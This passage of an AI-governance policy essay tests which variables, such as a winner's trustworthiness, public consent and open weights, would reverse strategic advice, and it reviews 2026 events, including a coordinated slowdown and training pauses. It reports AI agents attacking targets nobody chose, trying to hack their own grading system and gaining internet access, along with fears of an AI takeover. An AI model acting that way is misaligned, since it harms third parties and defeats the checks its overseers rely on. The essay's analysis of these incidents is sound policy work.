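Two publications from Fudan University start from different concerns. *Global AI Governance*, an article on China's approach, describes a world where rules are fragmented, technology is concentrated, and countries have very unequal capacities to govern AI. The journal *Global AI Innovative Governance* treats data, computing power, models, standards and platforms as new resources for governing, and emphasizes that countries are at different stages of development.

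The American and British frameworks cover concentration well, and CFR's survey covers fragmented rules. None of the ten treats a country's capacity to govern as a variable, even though it affects some of their advice. A country without trained inspectors, for example, can't stop chip smuggling even if its leaders want to. An AI agreement could therefore fail because some members can't comply, as well as because they cheat. Arab News' *AI's shadow global governance*, an opinion piece, also looks beyond the American–Chinese rivalry and traces the connections among many national and multilateral AI strategies.

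The frameworks also leave out access, meaning who can use the best AI and at what price. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a popular blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu expects society to move toward one of two extremes. In one, which he calls communism, living standards rise greatly. In the other, which he compares to the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, a few technology companies control most resources and only a tiny minority can use the most advanced AI. He wants frontier AI to be open and cheap for everyone, and doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it.

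For Liu, a long American lead is therefore a danger in itself. A government in the Global South might reason similarly when Washington asks it to enforce chip controls. It has a reason to help if it expects cheap access to American AI, but it may prefer an open Chinese model if it expects to be shut out. One engineer and one university can't represent China, least of all its government, but they do show that the checklist reflects where its sources come from.

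### When an omission does harm

Omitting a variable is harmful if some plausible value of that variable would reverse the advice. One can test this with a simple model.

Suppose a government can act alone or seek a deal. Acting alone succeeds with probability 0.8, and a deal holds with probability 0.5. A good outcome is worth 1 and a bad one 0. If the government ignores the leader's trustworthiness, it compares 0.8 with 0.5 and acts alone.

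But a successful project leads to a good outcome only if the winner uses its power well. Call the probability of this *q*:

*value of acting alone = 0.8 × q*

*value of a deal = 0.5*

The two are equal when *q* = 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625. Someone who trusts the winner might put *q* at 0.9, and someone who fears a domestic takeover might put it at 0.4, which would make acting alone worth 0.72 and 0.32 respectively. Both estimates are plausible and they lie on opposite sides of the threshold, so this omission is harmful.

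The threshold depends on the other assumptions. If a failed deal leaves the government to race from a worse position, with a 0.4 chance of success, rather than ending in disaster, the deal is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 × *q*. Acting alone is then better only if *q* is above 0.83. The government would need even more confidence in the winner, because a failed deal would do less harm.

The same omission can be harmless in other frameworks. Barnett and Scher, for example, expect the winner to lose control of its AI. Suppose the winner has only a 10 percent chance of keeping control. Acting alone is then worth at most 0.1, even if the winner is perfectly trustworthy, so a deal with a 0.5 chance of holding is better at every value of *q*. Their advice to seek a halt therefore doesn't require an estimate of the leader's character, though it would if alignment turned out to be easy enough for the winner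 to have a better than even chance of keeping control.

Testing one variable at a time can miss cases where two low values together change which option is better. Suppose the government's best estimate is 0.8 for both *q* and the chance of success, and either could be as low as 0.65. If only one is that low, acting alone is worth 0.52, which is still more than the deal, but if both are, it is worth about 0.42, which is less. A planner should also test variables together when they are likely to go wrong for the same reason, as when a rushed and secretive project is both less safe and less accountable.

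The hardest part of the test is choosing the plausible range of values. Without evidence, almost any value is plausible, so nearly every omission looks harmful. The test is most useful when history, experiments or disagreement among informed people can narrow the range.

### The case for leaving variables out

A short framework is easier to use and criticize. Readers can see which cell they disagree with in the chart by Martin and colleagues, but few could find the error in a model with 18 axes. Adding a variable that nobody can estimate may also make the advice worse. If an author guesses that *q* is 0.7, that guess decides between acting alone and making a deal, but the calculation makes the decision look more rigorous than a guess.

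No list of variables can be fully complete, either. Hendrycks and colleagues describe much of AI risk management as "wicked problems", which have no clear boundary and change whenever someone tries to solve them. For example, better security protects a model from theft but makes rivals more suspicious. If they are right, governments will keep encountering variables that no author listed, and being able to revise a strategy may be more useful than adding another variable to the list.

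These arguments justify keeping frameworks short, but not hiding their assumptions. Other authors could list their assumptions in a brief appendix, as Barnett and Scher did, and add the threshold at which their advice would reverse.

Simplicity is also a weaker reason for leaving out a variable when every framework leaves out the same one. If one framework omits verification, a government can consult another that includes it, but none of these ten covers public consent.

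### The omissions and the events of 2026

In 2026, several of the neglected variables began to affect what AI developers did.

The clearest case is the slowdown that leading developers endorsed in September. In June, Anthropic had called for a coordinated and verifiable way to slow down if AI began improving itself too quickly (The Irish Times, 2026, *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles*). In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for this (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Each laboratory thought it would lose too much by slowing down alone, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares to a prisoner's dilemma.

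A swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. Before he published his essay, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) had described such behavior as a "warning shot to us all."

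Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Only Anthropic committed to a specific step that day. Two months later, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

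Martin and colleagues allowed for this, since they expected warning shots to make coordination easier. *AI 2040* did too, although in its scenario Washington is persuaded by seeing alarming models. In reality, the executives acted before Washington did, and *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists pushback from President Trump among the obstacles. An agreement among competing American companies also falls between Greenblatt's Plan C, which is for one leading company, and Plan B, which is for the American government.

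The change in Anthropic's advice is some evidence that its earlier omissions mattered. Its May 2026 paper on China left out alignment difficulty, verification and warning shots, and advised America to extend its lead. In September, Amodei relied on all three and advised using part of the lead for safety. The comparison is imperfect because the two texts address different questions.

The size of the democracies' lead over China still limits the plan. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but Berkowitz quotes him as saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Anthropic's May paper put the lead at several months or more. Unless it is much longer than several months, the democracies can't gain a year or two without China's help.

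Training pauses were closer to what the frameworks had described, but the real ones were much shorter. Anthropic paused some training after its agents went rogue (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, November 2026). Greenblatt's Plan C, the closest match, allows 2 to 9 months. An eleven-day pause uses up little of a lead of several months, though it would matter more in a fast takeoff.

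On November 3, Americans voted on 41 local measures in ten states and sided against data centers in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). No framework had an axis for public consent, and Aschenbrenner assumes that America can find the sites and power it needs. Hendrycks and colleagues advise building data centers far from cities, which would move more of them to rural places, whose residents may also object. So far the omission looks harmless, since companies can build elsewhere. It would harm the case for racing if local opposition delayed the largest data centers by longer than the American lead.

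The frameworks paid even less attention to dependence on capital markets. Bostrom and Anthropic make capital and energy an axis, but they mean hardware and chips, and CFG set aside a global economic crisis as an upstream factor. The leading developers now disagree about whether investors make caution harder. Berkowitz writes that Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Anthropic went public in November and raised about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026).

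The 2013 race model can represent this pressure as higher enmity, since a rival's success does more harm to a company whose share price depends on winning. Armstrong and colleagues didn't have shareholders in mind, but their model suggests that a stock listing could make a developer less careful even if its managers' views stayed the same.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are now only some months behind the best closed ones, and the strongest open ones are Chinese. Several frameworks take open weights into account. CFG makes downloadable weights a core parameter, Martin and colleagues include deliberate open release among the ways technology spreads, and Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep dangerous weights away from rogue actors. Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* concentrate on theft. Better security at American laboratories can prevent theft, but it can't stop a Chinese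 company from giving away its own model. If American companies slowed down by six months and Chinese ones didn't, criminals as well as governments could soon download AI close to the frontier, and nobody could take it back. For Sullivan and Feldman, this would be a reason to plan for World Three, where defenses matter more than secrecy.
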